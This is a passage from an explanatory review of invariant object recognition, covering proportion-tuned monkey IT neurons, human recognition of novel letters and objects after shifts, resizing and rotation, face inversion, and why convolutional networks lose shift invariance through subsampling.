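A neuron that responds similarly to a small fish and a large one may be detecting a single feature of the fish at any size, or the proportion between two of its parts. Resizing the whole fish cannot distinguish these explanations. In the experiment described earlier, Vighneshvel and Arun distinguished them by resizing the two parts of each shape independently, so that only two of the four versions kept the original proportions.

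The 103 neurons and 12 shapes gave 1,236 combinations, and the size of the parts affected the response in 30 percent of them. In 120 combinations, or about 10 percent, the effect of one part's size depended on the size of the other, as expected if the neuron is sensitive to proportion. Chance would produce about 62 such cases at the 5 percent significance threshold. However, neurons that showed the effect with half of the shapes also tended to show it with the other half, which chance would not produce. When the effect occurred, the two versions with the original proportions differed the most in their pixels, but the responses to them differed by only 5.5 spikes per second on average. Responses to other pairs of versions differed by 6.8 to 9.8.

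Vighneshvel and Arun propose that signals from the two parts inhibit each other. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second when both parts are small and at 18 when either one doubles in size. If both double, each adds 8 spikes per second, but mutual inhibition could subtract 16 and return the rate to 10. The timing of the neurons' responses offers some support for this idea. When the two parts touched, sensitivity to their proportion and sensitivity to their size peaked together, about 110 milliseconds after the image appeared. When a gap separated the parts, sensitivity to proportion peaked about 40 milliseconds later than sensitivity to the size of the larger part, as expected if signals about separated parts take longer to interact.

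The monkeys only had to look at the shapes, so the experiment doesn't show how common sensitivity to proportion would be if they had to judge size.

### Unfamiliar letters at new sizes

People recognise familiar objects well despite changes in size. Lindeberg cites an experiment by Biederman and Cooper in which people recognised a line drawing they had already seen equally fast whether its size was the same or different. But people have seen most common objects at many sizes, so these results may reflect example-based invariance. Testing intrinsic invariance requires shapes that the participants have never seen.

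Han and colleagues tested people who could not read Korean on Korean letters. Participants looked at a dot in the centre of the screen while two letters appeared two seconds apart, each for 33 milliseconds, and then said whether the letters were the same or different. There were 27 target letters, each with a different letter as its distractor, and chance accuracy was 50%.

In the size test, both letters appeared at the centre of gaze. Ten people saw pairs of letters half a degree or 2 degrees tall, with the two letters either the same size or different sizes. Average accuracy exceeded 85 percent in every condition. With letters of half a degree and 5 degrees, a tenfold difference, it exceeded 83 percent. Neither change of size had a statistically significant effect, whichever size came first. An experiment with ten people could miss a drop of a few points but would probably have detected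 a large one.

Three Korean readers did the same task and scored above 92 percent. Changes of size affected them no differently from the other participants, though only a very large difference would be detectable in a group of three.

Signals that tolerate such changes arise quickly in the human brain. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* reviews studies that used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In one study, signals that identified an object despite a change of position emerged about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. In another, tolerance of size peaked before tolerance of position. Ratan Murty and Arun found that in monkey IT cortex, tolerance of size and position both come before tolerance of rotation.

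### The V-shaped window

Han and colleagues then kept the letters the same size and changed their position. Letters half a degree tall appeared up to 3 degrees from the centre of gaze, 1-degree letters up to 2.5 degrees and 2-degree letters up to 7 degrees. In some trials, the first letter appeared at the centre and the second to the side, and in others the order was reversed. In a third kind of trial, both letters appeared at the same distance from the centre but on opposite sides. The letters appeared on the left or right at random so that participants could not look there in advance. Han and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60 percent when both letters appeared at the centre, which left 9 to 11 people for each letter size.

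Changes of position affected recognition more than changes of size had. When the first letter appeared at the centre, people still recognised 2-degree letters accurately 7 degrees away, but their accuracy with half-degree letters fell significantly at 1 degree. On a graph with eccentricity on the horizontal axis and letter size on the vertical axis, the region where accuracy exceeds 85 percent is roughly V-shaped, because small letters are recognisable only near the centre and larger letters over a wider range.

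A boundary that would fit these results is

s = 0.4 + 0.2E,

where s is the smallest letter that people recognise after it has moved to eccentricity E, both in degrees. At 1 degree, the smallest letter would be 0.6 degrees tall, so a half-degree letter fails. At 7 degrees it would be 1.8 degrees tall, so a 2-degree letter succeeds. The numbers are only an illustration, because Han and colleagues tested few combinations and estimated the values between them.

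Visual acuity has a similar boundary. Earlier studies found that the size of the smallest legible letter increases in proportion to eccentricity. Because people cannot recognise a letter that they cannot make out, Han and colleagues distinguished a window of visibility from a window of invariance inside it. To measure the window of visibility, they tested the three Korean readers, who scored above 85 percent at the furthest positions tested for each size. The letters were evidently legible there, so Han and colleagues attributed the other participants' poorer results to limited invariance.

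Accuracy was also lower when the first letter appeared in the periphery and the second at the centre than in the reverse order. Han and colleagues consider the central-first order more natural, since people normally look straight at an unfamiliar object. They suggest that earlier studies found little tolerance of position partly because participants had to learn the shapes in the periphery.

### A network with a coarse periphery

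To explain these results, Han and colleagues compared an ordinary CNN with an eccentricity-dependent network. The second network received ten crops of each image, all centred on the same point and each 1.5 times as wide as the previous one, from about half a degree to about 19 degrees. It processed smaller crops at higher resolution, applied the same filters to all ten, and could pool the results.

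This design makes the network tolerant of changes in size. If a letter at the centre becomes 1.5 times as large, it looks the same in the next larger crop as it did in the smaller one, so pooling over the crops gives nearly the same result. Position still matters, because a letter 5 degrees from the centre falls only within crops more than 10 degrees wide, which are coarse. The further out a letter lies, the larger it has to be for the network to recognise it, which produces a V-shaped window.

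Han and colleagues trained a CNN and an eccentricity-dependent network on handwritten digits of various sizes at various positions. They then showed the networks pairs of Korean letters and counted two letters as the same if a network's responses to them correlated strongly enough. The CNN handled changes of size less well than the other network and people. It handled changes of position too well to match people, since its accuracy did not fall with eccentricity. The eccentricity-dependent network tolerated changes of size, and its accuracy fell towards the periphery, though less steeply for large letters.

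The match with human vision is less impressive than it sounds, because Han and colleagues tried several arrangements of filters and pooling and reported the one that fit the human data best. They also had to modify the model to reproduce the effect of order, since a simple correlation between two letters is the same whichever comes first. They let the network store the first letter separately at every resolution but pool its responses to the second letter over all resolutions. The network then stored both sharp and coarse versions of a first letter seen at the centre, but only coarse versions of one seen in the periphery. This is a plausible account of why order matters, but the researchers adopted it after seeing the human results.

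### What to compare a shifted letter with

Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, argue that Han and colleagues' measure does not isolate tolerance to changes of position. In the plots of the V-shaped windows, the baseline is a trial with both letters at the centre, where vision is sharpest. In every other trial, at least one letter is in the periphery, so a drop in accuracy could come from the change of position or from poorer acuity.

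Blything and colleagues prefer a baseline in which both letters appear at the same place in the periphery, to be compared with trials in which the second letter appears equally far out on the opposite side. Acuity is then about equal in the two conditions, but only the second requires tolerance of position. Han and colleagues had run both conditions and reported the results in their supplement. Blything and colleagues replotted those results and found similar accuracy in the two conditions at every letter size. For 2-degree letters 7 degrees from fixation, the shift from one side to the other is 14 degrees, or seven times the height of the letter.

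Blything and colleagues also reject the argument from Korean readers. Korean readers have years of practice recognising blurred letters in the periphery, because the outer letters of a word fall there when the eyes rest on its middle. They need to see only enough to choose between known letters. A person who has never seen the letter has to remember the shape itself, and may fail because the first view was too blurred. Blything and colleagues suggest that this also explains the effect of order, because a blurred shape may be harder to hold in memory for two seconds than a sharp one.

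The criticism of the baseline is sound, but the replotted data give less support to complete tolerance, especially with the smallest letters. People who can barely make out a letter on either side will do badly in both conditions, so equal scores can't show whether a shift impairs recognition. The 2-degree letters provide better evidence because people could still see them well enough at 7 degrees.

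Blything and colleagues also tried a simpler model than the eccentricity-dependent network. They added speckles of noise to the images given to VGG-16, with more noise further from the centre. They first trained it on digits at many positions and sizes, then taught it to sort Korean letters into two groups at a single position. It did nearly as well at the opposite position as at the trained one, and it did worse with small letters far from the centre in both cases. A CNN with a noisy periphery can therefore reproduce the effects of letter size and eccentricity on accuracy. It does not reproduce the effect of order, and the experiment did not test changes of size between learning and recognition, where the eccentricity-dependent network had its clearest advantage.

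### Shifts of up to 18 degrees

The same group ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020). They taught 70 people, ten per experiment, to sort 24 unfamiliar three-dimensional objects into categories A and B. The objects came in pairs that had similar parts in different arrangements, so people had to learn the whole object rather than a single detail. Each object was 5 degrees across. An eye tracker monitored participants' gaze, and a mask replaced the object if they looked more than 1.5 degrees from the central cross. In most experiments, participants trained until they had sorted all 24 objects correctly in a row.

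In one experiment, people who had learned the objects at the centre were 94 percent correct 9 degrees away when they could look at the object for as long as they liked before answering. The table gives results from experiments that showed the test objects for only 100 milliseconds. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Where participants learned the objects | Trained place, 9° out | Centre of gaze | New place, 9° out |
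|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | – | 97% | 82% |
| Centre and 9° to one side | 93% | 95% | 85% |
| Centre, then half the objects 9° to each side | 83% | 93% | 81% |
| 9° to one side only | not tested | 88% | 84% |
| Half the objects 9° to each side | 97% | not tested | 89% |

In the last two rows, the object appeared 18 degrees from where participants had learned it. They still performed well above chance, so people can recognise new objects even when they are not near where they learned them.

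The two peripheral places have equal eccentricity, so comparing their columns separates the effect of a shift from the effect of poor acuity. Accuracy fell from 93 to 85 percent in the second row and from 97 to 89 in the last, and about four fifths of the advantage over guessing remained in each case. In the third row it fell by only two points, but these participants had trained to a looser standard in the periphery and did worse even at the trained place. Blything and colleagues therefore claim extreme tolerance, not complete invariance. They did not find the effect of order, since people who had trained only in the periphery did about as well at new places as people who had trained only at the centre.

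People can sometimes turn an odd shape into a verbal description, such as "a bizarre telephone", and recognise that instead. Blything and colleagues asked 20 other people to rate how much the objects resembled familiar things, and the average rating was 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. Objects rated as more familiar tended to be easier to recognise after a shift, but the relation was not significant after shifts of 18 degrees, and accuracy for the five least familiar objects approached 90 percent. Verbal descriptions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the tolerance, though participants who sort the same 24 objects repeatedly have time to invent descriptions that would not show up in the ratings.

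Another limitation is that the researchers left out 17 other people who failed to finish the training within 90 minutes, so the results describe only people who could learn the objects well.

### Why the results differ

Han and colleagues' V-shaped window conflicts less with these large shifts than the two groups' conclusions suggest. At 9 degrees from the centre, the illustrative boundary above would put the smallest recognisable shape at 2.2 degrees, and Blything and colleagues used objects more than twice that size. Both sets of data are consistent with good recognition of large shapes far from the centre and poor recognition of small ones. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the limit comes from acuity or from a lack of invariance.

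Other studies conflict, and Blything and colleagues review several. Dill and Fahle (1998) found that people compared two patterns more easily at the same position than when one was shifted by only 2 degrees. Afraz and Cavanagh (2008) found that seeing one face changed the appearance of the next face less when the two were 4 degrees apart, and less still at 6 degrees. By contrast, Dill and Edelman (2001) found full tolerance of an 8-degree shift with shapes made of scrambled animal parts, and Bowers, Vankov and Ludwig (2016) found high accuracy after shifts of 13 degrees.

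The choice of shapes probably explains part of the difference. The studies that found little tolerance used patterns that were unlike real objects and often differed only in fine detail. To tell them apart, people may have to rely on early visual areas, where each neuron responds to a small part of the visual field. Neurons with larger receptive fields can distinguish shapes that differ in the arrangement of their parts, as real objects do.

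The studies also used different tasks. Most participants in the older studies, and in the one by Han and colleagues, had to remember a single glimpse for a moment, whereas those in Blything and colleagues' experiments learned each object until they knew it. The face study instead measured an aftereffect, which could arise at an early stage even if later stages recognise the face well. Blything and colleagues suggest that people may store two representations of an object, one of its shape regardless of position and another tied to the occasion on which they saw it. Performance could then seem tolerant or intolerant of changes in position depending on which representation the task uses.

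Whether learning carries over to a new position may also depend on the direction of the shift. Harris and Sagi (2018), in *Visual learning with reduced adaptation is eccentricity-specific*, trained five people to judge whether three slanted lines, hidden among horizontal ones, formed a row or a column. They measured how much time people needed between each picture and the mask that followed it. After four days of training at 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, this time had fallen from 95 to 65 milliseconds. At 8 degrees, the same people needed 110 milliseconds, close to the 118 that beginners needed. In earlier experiments with the same kind of training, the improvement had carried over fully to a new position at the same distance from the centre of gaze.

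Finding slanted lines is a simpler task than recognising an object, and the study tested only five people. But the result exposes a gap in the comparison between opposite sides, which controls for acuity by keeping eccentricity constant and so can't show what happens when a shape moves towards or away from the centre. In Blything and colleagues' experiments, people who had learned the objects only at 9 degrees scored 88 percent at the centre, where they could see best, while another group scored 97 percent at the peripheral places where it had trained. The comparison is loose because the second group had also practised with 100-millisecond glimpses, like those in the test, in two blocks of training instead of one. Still, it suggests that a change of eccentricity, which every eye movement towards an object produces, can itself reduce accuracy.

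## Rotation in the picture plane in human and monkey vision

People tolerate rotation in the picture plane less well than changes of position or size. They can recognise rotated shapes, but they usually take longer, and they make many more mistakes with upside-down faces.

Part of the reason may be that simple cells in V1 are sharply tuned to orientation. Rotating a figure, unlike moving or resizing it, changes the orientation of its edges, so cells with different preferred orientations respond to it. Experience may also matter, since people seldom see most objects upside down and so have fewer chances to learn that tilted views belong to the same object.

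### Naming rotated objects

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, timed people as they named drawings of common things. In the first experiment, 16 students named 36 watercolours at six orientations, 60 degrees apart. They went through the set six times, seeing each drawing at a new angle each time. In the first round, a drawing turned by 120 degrees took 102 milliseconds longer to name than an upright one, or about 0.85 milliseconds per degree. The same turn added 280 milliseconds, or 2.3 per degree, for another 12 students who named black-and-white outline drawings. Jolicoeur suggested that the watercolours were easier because rotation leaves an object's colours unchanged.

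People recognized upside-down outline drawings faster than the trend from the other angles predicted. Some of the objects, such as a television set, look much the same either way up. A half turn also returns every edge to its original orientation, which may help recognition.

Practice flattened the slope only for the drawings that people had practised. Jolicoeur had 36 students name one set of drawings for five rounds and then switch to a new set, for which the slope was as steep as in the first round. The students had evidently not learned a general skill of recognising rotated objects. *The effect of prior experience on recognition thresholds for plane-disoriented pictures* (1999) reports the same for pictures that people saw only briefly. Experience with an object reduced the effect of its orientation but did not remove it, so the invariance was example-based and incomplete.

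Rotating an object can make people slower to name it without making them less accurate. In *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing* (2008), Harris, Dux and colleagues asked 15 people to name objects in greyscale photographs they had not seen before. Naming time rose by 0.67 milliseconds per degree of rotation, so an upside-down object took about 121 milliseconds longer to name than an upright one. Accuracy was about the same at every angle.

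Single letters are an exception. In *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits*, Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues (1978) asked eight people to name the characters G, J, R, 2, 5 and 7 at six angles. The angle made no significant difference for normally printed characters. Jolicoeur's explanation is that readers have had a lot of practice with letters, and that simple shapes need little practice. But in an experiment he describes, people saw each character briefly before a mask replaced it, and their errors rose in proportion to its tilt. Rotation also greatly impairs the reading of words and sentences, as Koriat and Norman (1989) point out.

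### Judging whether a letter is backward

In *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, Cooper and Shepard (1973) had eight people decide whether each of the same six characters was normal or mirror-reversed. Average response time rose from about 500 milliseconds for upright characters to 1,000 for upside-down ones, gently near the upright and more steeply further away. *Mirror-normal difference in the late phase of mental rotation* reports the same pattern for normal characters, with times of 816, 891, 1,115 and 1,506 milliseconds at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees. The first 60 degrees added 75 milliseconds and the last 60 added 391.

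Cooper and Shepard's explanation is mental rotation, in which people imagine the character turning until it is upright and then compare it with the normal version in memory. To test this, they let people prepare by showing them an outline of the upright character for two seconds, followed by an arrow pointing to where the top of the test character would be. When the arrow stayed for a full second, people answered in about 400 milliseconds at every angle. When it stayed for only a tenth of a second, response times rose with angle as steeply as without any preparation. People said they had used the full second to imagine the character turning into place.

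Practice doesn't reduce the effect of angle on response time in tasks of this kind. When Jolicoeur asked 12 students which way an object would face if it were upright, the effect was as large in the sixth round as in the first. The slopes below are the extra response time divided by the angle.

| Task | Extra time | Milliseconds per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Is the character mirror-reversed? (Cooper and Shepard) | 500 ms at 180° | 2.8 |
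| Is the character mirror-reversed? Normal characters only (*Mirror-normal difference in the late phase of mental rotation*) | 690 ms at 180° | 3.8 |
| Which way would the object face? (Jolicoeur) | 425 ms at 180° | 2.4 |
| Naming outline drawings, first round (Jolicoeur) | 280 ms at 120° | 2.3 |
| Naming watercolours, first round (Jolicoeur) | 102 ms at 120° | 0.85 |
| Naming new photographs (Harris and colleagues) | 121 ms at 180° | 0.67 |
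| Naming normally printed characters (Corballis and colleagues) | not significant | near 0 |

### Rotating before or after recognition

These slopes may mean that people rotate the image before they recognise it. *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition* (Tarr and Pinker, 1989) describes the hypothesis that people store each object in memory in one standard orientation and mentally rotate the incoming shape to match, which would be a form of canonicalisation. Jolicoeur's results gave this hypothesis some support. For the same 34 drawings at angles up to 120 degrees, naming slowed by about as much per degree as judging which way the object faced.

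*An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of ‘Stopped Processing’* sets out a logical difficulty with the hypothesis. To turn an object the short way back to upright, a person has to know which way up it is, and that seems to require knowing what it is. If people guessed the direction, an object tilted by 60 degrees would need a turn of 60 or 300 degrees, and one tilted by 120 degrees would need 120 or 240. The average is 180 in both cases, so average naming time would not rise with angle. Corballis and colleagues mention, though they think it unlikely, that people might rotate the image in both directions at once and stop as soon as one version looks familiar. People might also find the top of an object without naming it, as Rock believed.

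Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998), in *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, tested directly for mental rotation. After someone watches a spinning wheel for a few seconds, a still picture seems to turn the opposite way. If people mentally turn a tilted picture upright, this illusory motion should speed them up when it goes in the same direction as their mental rotation and slow them down when it goes against it. It did so for 24 people who judged which way objects faced, though mainly when the illusory motion was clockwise. Another 24 people, who named the objects, were slower with tilted pictures, but the illusory motion did not affect them. In a second experiment the pictures really turned, at about 143 degrees per second, and again the motion affected only the judgements of direction. Response times for naming and judging direction can therefore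 increase with tilt at similar rates without the two tasks sharing a mechanism.

The other interpretation is that people recognise a shape first and rotate it only when they need to know its handedness. This explains why the time taken to name a letter hardly depends on its angle, while the time taken to judge whether it is backward does. It also predicts that b, d, p and q should be hard to name when tilted, since their names depend on their handedness and orientation, and a later experiment confirmed this. The simplest version of this interpretation is incomplete, though, because Corballis and colleagues found that backward characters took about 40 milliseconds longer to name than normal ones. They concluded that people have some weak information about handedness before any rotation.

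Harris and colleagues tested whether people recognize an object before its angle has any effect. In their experiment, 102 people named upright photographs, each preceded by a briefly flashed picture that they were told to ignore. They named the photograph faster if the flashed picture showed the same object and lasted at least 70 milliseconds. This benefit did not depend significantly on the angle of the flashed picture. When the flash lasted 350 milliseconds, the benefit was 106 milliseconds for upright pictures and 130 for upside-down ones. Harris and colleagues concluded that the brain first identifies an object regardless of its orientation, and that the effect of rotation arises later, when a person fixes the object in short-term memory in order to report it.

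The experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect of angle at shorter durations. After flashes of 141 milliseconds, the benefit ranged from 31 to 104 milliseconds across angles with no clear trend, so the measurements were noisy. The participants had also named every object upright beforehand. And a flashed picture could speed up naming through its parts, such as a wheel or a handle, even if the brain had not yet identified the whole object.

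Harris and colleagues also mention models that produce a slope without rotating anything. Suppose a person names an object once the evidence for it reaches 100 units. If an upright dog supplies one unit per millisecond, naming it takes 100 milliseconds. If fewer neurons respond to a dog tilted by 120 degrees, and it supplies only half a unit per millisecond, naming it takes 200. The difference is 0.83 milliseconds per degree, close to Jolicoeur's figure for watercolours. Such a model could explain why practice helps only with practised objects, because seeing a dog at new angles would strengthen the response to tilted dogs but not to tilted kettles.

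On balance, the evidence suggests that people recognise objects without first mentally rotating them. The motion experiments are strong evidence against mental rotation as the usual way people name objects, but they do not show whether the remaining effect of orientation comes from slower accumulation of evidence or from a later reporting stage.

### Upside-down faces

Rotating most objects slows recognition by a fraction of a second, but rotating a face can prevent people from recognizing it. *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory* reports that 202 people were 78.6 percent correct with upright faces and 53.6 percent correct with inverted ones. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 2.10, so the average drop was about twice the standard deviation of the drops across people.

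Inversion has less effect on other objects than on faces. Persike, Meinhardt-Injac and Meinhardt (2014), in *The face inversion effect in opponent-stimulus rivalry*, showed an upright picture to one eye and its inverted copy to the other, so that people's perception alternated between the two. The upright picture dominated about 70 percent of the time for faces and about 60 percent for houses, with effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.33. These effect sizes can be compared with each other, but not with the 2.10 above, which comes from a different task.

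*Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans* reports a larger gap, with inversion lowering people's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points for human faces and 0.4 for the interiors of houses. The interiors were so easy (94 percent correct), though, that the test may have missed a small drop. But faces are probably not unique. In *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces*, inversion did not increase errors significantly more for human faces than for chimpanzee or marmoset faces, or even for plants.

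*Face pareidolia in the brain* describes two common explanations for the effect of inverting a face. One is that people see an upright face as a whole but must examine an inverted one feature by feature. The other is that people almost always see faces upright and become expert only at that orientation. The two are compatible, because people could learn to see faces as wholes from their experience with upright ones.

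Researchers also disagree about whether inversion changes the kind of processing or only makes it less efficient. In *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks*, Meinhardt, Meinhardt-Injac and Persike (2019) used upright and inverted faces to test 314 students on face memory, face perception and attention to faces. Inversion strongly impaired performance, but the tests correlated with one another in nearly the same way at both orientations, which suggests that people use the same abilities for both. This evidence is indirect, though, because correlations between people's scores don't measure how they process faces.

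In *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*, Taubert, Van Belle and colleagues (2018) recorded 57 neurons in a region of monkey IT cortex that responds mainly to faces. They trained a simple classifier to identify 12 human faces from the neurons' firing rates. It was right 38.6 percent of the time for upright faces and 36.5 percent for inverted ones, where chance was 8.3 percent. A classifier trained on upright faces and tested on inverted ones was right 10.1 percent of the time, no better than chance. The neurons therefore distinguished inverted faces about as well as upright ones, but with a different pattern of activity.

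When Taubert and colleagues halved the size of the faces instead, a classifier trained on large faces was still right 29.6 percent of the time on small ones. They note that macaques show no inversion effect in their behaviour, so the monkey result does not explain human errors.

### A balanced comparison in IT neurons

Taubert and colleagues did not match the half turn to the halving of size, so their result may partly reflect that a half turn is the bigger change. Ratan Murty and Arun avoided this problem by matching how much each change altered the pixels. They recorded from 127 IT neurons in two monkeys that looked at a central dot while ten objects (four animals, four cars, a motorbike and a shoe) appeared for 200 milliseconds each. They tested two levels of change. The smaller, described earlier, was equivalent to turning an object 30 degrees in depth. For the larger, they turned each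 object 75 degrees in depth and found the change of size, position or picture-plane angle that altered the pixels by the same total amount. On average, this meant shrinking the object to 0.71 of its size, shifting it 2.7 degrees of visual angle or rotating it about 40 degrees in the picture plane.

For each neuron, they correlated its responses to the ten original images with its responses to the ten changed ones to measure how well it kept its preferences among the objects. After the smaller change, roughly half of the neurons had a significant correlation, with no difference among the four kinds of change. After the larger change, 42 percent kept their preferences across size or position, but only 28 percent did across rotation in the picture plane or in depth.

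Neurons that tolerated one kind of change tended to tolerate the others. If tolerance to changes in size and position were independent, about 23 neurons would be expected to have both, but 31 did. The monkeys' IT cortex therefore does not seem to contain separate groups of neurons for separate invariances.

Ratan Murty and Arun also trained a linear classifier to identify the objects from the whole population's responses to the original images, and tested it on the changed ones. After the larger change, it did better across size and position than across either kind of rotation. The table gives its accuracy for three groups of four objects and how long after the image appeared accuracy peaked. Chance accuracy was 25 percent.

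| Objects | Size | Position | Picture-plane rotation | Rotation in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, animal, motorbike, shoe | 82% (100 ms) | 66% (100 ms) | 50% (120 ms) | 43% (160 ms) |
| Four animals | 52% (120 ms) | 55% (140 ms) | 49% (160 ms) | 32% (180 ms) |
| Four cars | 43% (120 ms) | 43% (120 ms) | 32% (100 ms) | 29% (140 ms) |

The order in accuracy is fairly consistent, but the order in time is less so. Picture-plane rotation peaked first for the cars, but accuracy was too low for the timing to mean much. To check the timing for all ten objects, Ratan Murty and Arun repeated the analysis on 100 random resamplings of the neurons. Picture-plane rotation peaked later than size in 97 percent of them and later than position in 78 percent. It did not differ in timing from rotation in depth. They also report very small p values, but calculated them as if the resamplings were independent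 observations, so the percentages are a better guide.

To test whether the order simply reflects how the images affect the earliest stages of vision, the researchers measured the same correlations in the raw pixels, a model of V1 and VGG-16. The pixels, the V1 model and the network's second layer showed little invariance, and the order of the four changes differed from that in IT. In the layer whose responses best matched IT, a late convolutional layer, invariance was again stronger for size and position than for either kind of rotation.

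Ratan Murty and Arun concluded that the order reflects how hard each invariance is to compute. The network result could also reflect VGG-16's training and design. It learned from photographs, in which objects appear at many sizes and positions but mostly upright, and it is designed to apply the same filters at every position. Both the network and the monkeys may be weak at rotation partly because they have seen little of it. Separating difficulty from experience would require an animal or a network that had seen all four changes equally often.

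### When rotation-tolerant signals appear in people

In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, published in April 2026, Moerel and colleagues timed the same process in the human brain using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Sixteen people watched sequences of 60 objects, each shown at eight orientations 45 degrees apart, and pressed a button whenever a dot at the centre changed. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, at a rate of 5 pictures per second in some sequences and 20 per second in others.

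At each moment after a picture appeared, a linear classifier used the EEG to predict which of the 60 objects the picture showed. In the fixed-rotation test, the classifier was trained and tested on the same orientation. In the rotation-tolerant test, it was trained on seven orientations and tested on the eighth.

| Pictures per second | Test | First clearly above chance | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
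| 5 | Fixed-rotation | 84 ms | 116 ms |
| 5 | Rotation-tolerant | 92 ms | 192 ms |
| 20 | Fixed-rotation | 96 ms | 116 ms |
| 20 | Rotation-tolerant | 112 ms | 120 ms |

At the slower rate, rotation-tolerant information appeared within 100 milliseconds but peaked near 200. Some of it could have come from properties other than shape that rotation leaves unchanged, such as an object's overall brightness. Moerel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing what the early layers of a neural network could explain, and the peak stayed at about 184 milliseconds. The test is fairly easy, though, because a classifier that has seen an object at 45 degrees to either side of the test angle has to generalise over a much smaller gap than one that has seen it only upright.

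In a feedforward account, recognition needs only one pass through the visual areas, from V1 to IT cortex, with no signals travelling back. The early onset fits this account. If signals take 50 to 70 milliseconds to reach the human visual cortex, and each of the next three areas adds about 10, as in monkeys, the first pass reaches the end of the pathway after about 80 to 100 milliseconds. The priming experiment is also consistent with this account, since 70-millisecond flashes were enough to help people regardless of angle.

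The late peak fits a purely feedforward account less well. At 20 pictures a second, the next picture arrives before signals from later areas have had much time to return and refine the earlier response. Rotation-tolerant information still appeared at this rate, but without an obvious late peak. Moerel and colleagues take this as a sign that returning signals help to build the rotation-tolerant representation. However, the fast sequence also weakened the fixed-rotation signal, so some of the loss may come from general interference between pictures. At the slower rate, the fixed-rotation signal also had a second peak, though a smaller one, so the late stage is not specific to rotation.

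In the earlier magnetoencephalography study that they cite, tolerance to changes in size peaked at 170 milliseconds and tolerance to changes in position at 180. The 192 milliseconds for rotation is only slightly later, and the studies used different pictures and methods. The delays between invariances in monkeys were mostly 20 to 60 milliseconds, long enough for signals to return from a later area but also for several more feedforward steps.

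## Translation in neural networks

People recognise new shapes less well after a shift of several degrees of visual angle. Some convolutional neural networks (CNNs) label a photograph correctly but give it a different label when it moves by one pixel, a shift that people cannot see. Researchers long assumed that this could not happen, because a CNN applies the same filters at every position. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces the assumption to Fukushima, who wrote that shifting the input did not affect the neocognitron's final response at all.

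### When a convolutional network is invariant to shifts

Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x. Suppose that shifting the image by δ shifts the whole map of responses by δ, so that the new map is r₂(x) = r(x − δ). Then

Σₓ r₂(x) = Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x).

Shifting the input moves a convolutional layer's responses to other positions without changing their values, so their sum and maximum stay the same. This is Pitts and McCulloch's argument about averaging over transformed copies of an input, with convolution supplying the copies.

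The result holds for any number of layers, as long as each one passes the shift on to the next. Filters do this, and so does ReLU, the usual nonlinear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero at each position separately. A CNN is therefore exactly invariant to shifts if it computes a response at every pixel in every layer and ends by summing each feature map over the whole image. Azulay and Weiss trained a network that never skipped pixels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It was about 80 percent accurate, like a similar network that did skip pixels. Shifts did not change its classifications, even for pictures of a size not used in training.

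Most networks in practical use don't fully meet the conditions for translation invariance. Older ones, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, end with layers that have a separate weight for each position on the map, so the effect of a response depends on where it occurs. Nearly all CNNs skip pixels, and most treat the border of the image differently from the middle.

### Skipping pixels

Subsampling in a CNN means keeping only some of the values on a feature map. A stride of 2, which keeps every second value in each direction, greatly reduces computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, calculates that keeping every value would multiply the computation in the later stages of one VGG network by 4, 16, 64 and 256.

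The table shows what happens when a layer keeps only the even positions in a row of eight, numbered 0 to 7. The sharp detector responds only when the feature is exactly at its centre, and the broad one also responds at half strength when the feature is one position to either side.

| Detector and place of the feature | Responses | Sum of all | Sum of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, feature at 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
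| Sharp, feature at 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad, feature at 4 | 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Broad, feature at 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0 | 2 | 1 |

When the feature moves from position 4 to position 5, the sharp detector's response disappears. If it moves two positions, to position 6, the response returns, because the kept values then shift by exactly one place.

Strides multiply from layer to layer. Five layers with a stride of 2 give a total factor of 32, and only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels are certain to leave the sums unchanged. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss studied, has a total factor of 60, so exact invariance holds for 1 in 60 horizontal shifts and 1 in 60 vertical shifts, or 1 in 3,600 of all shifts. Zhang confirmed the pattern in a VGG network. The layers before the first subsampling were perfectly equivariant, and after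 that the spacing between shifts that preserved equivariance doubled with each further subsampling.

### Shiftability and the sampling theorem

The broad detector in the table keeps its sum because its responses vary more gradually. Azulay and Weiss make this precise with a property called shiftability, a term they take from a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues. A response r is shiftable if its value at every position x can be interpolated from the values at the kept positions xᵢ:

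r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation curve. Summing both sides over x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the total of the curve B, which is the same wherever the curve is centred. The sum over the kept positions is thus a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions. Since a shift doesn't change the full sum, it doesn't change the kept one either.

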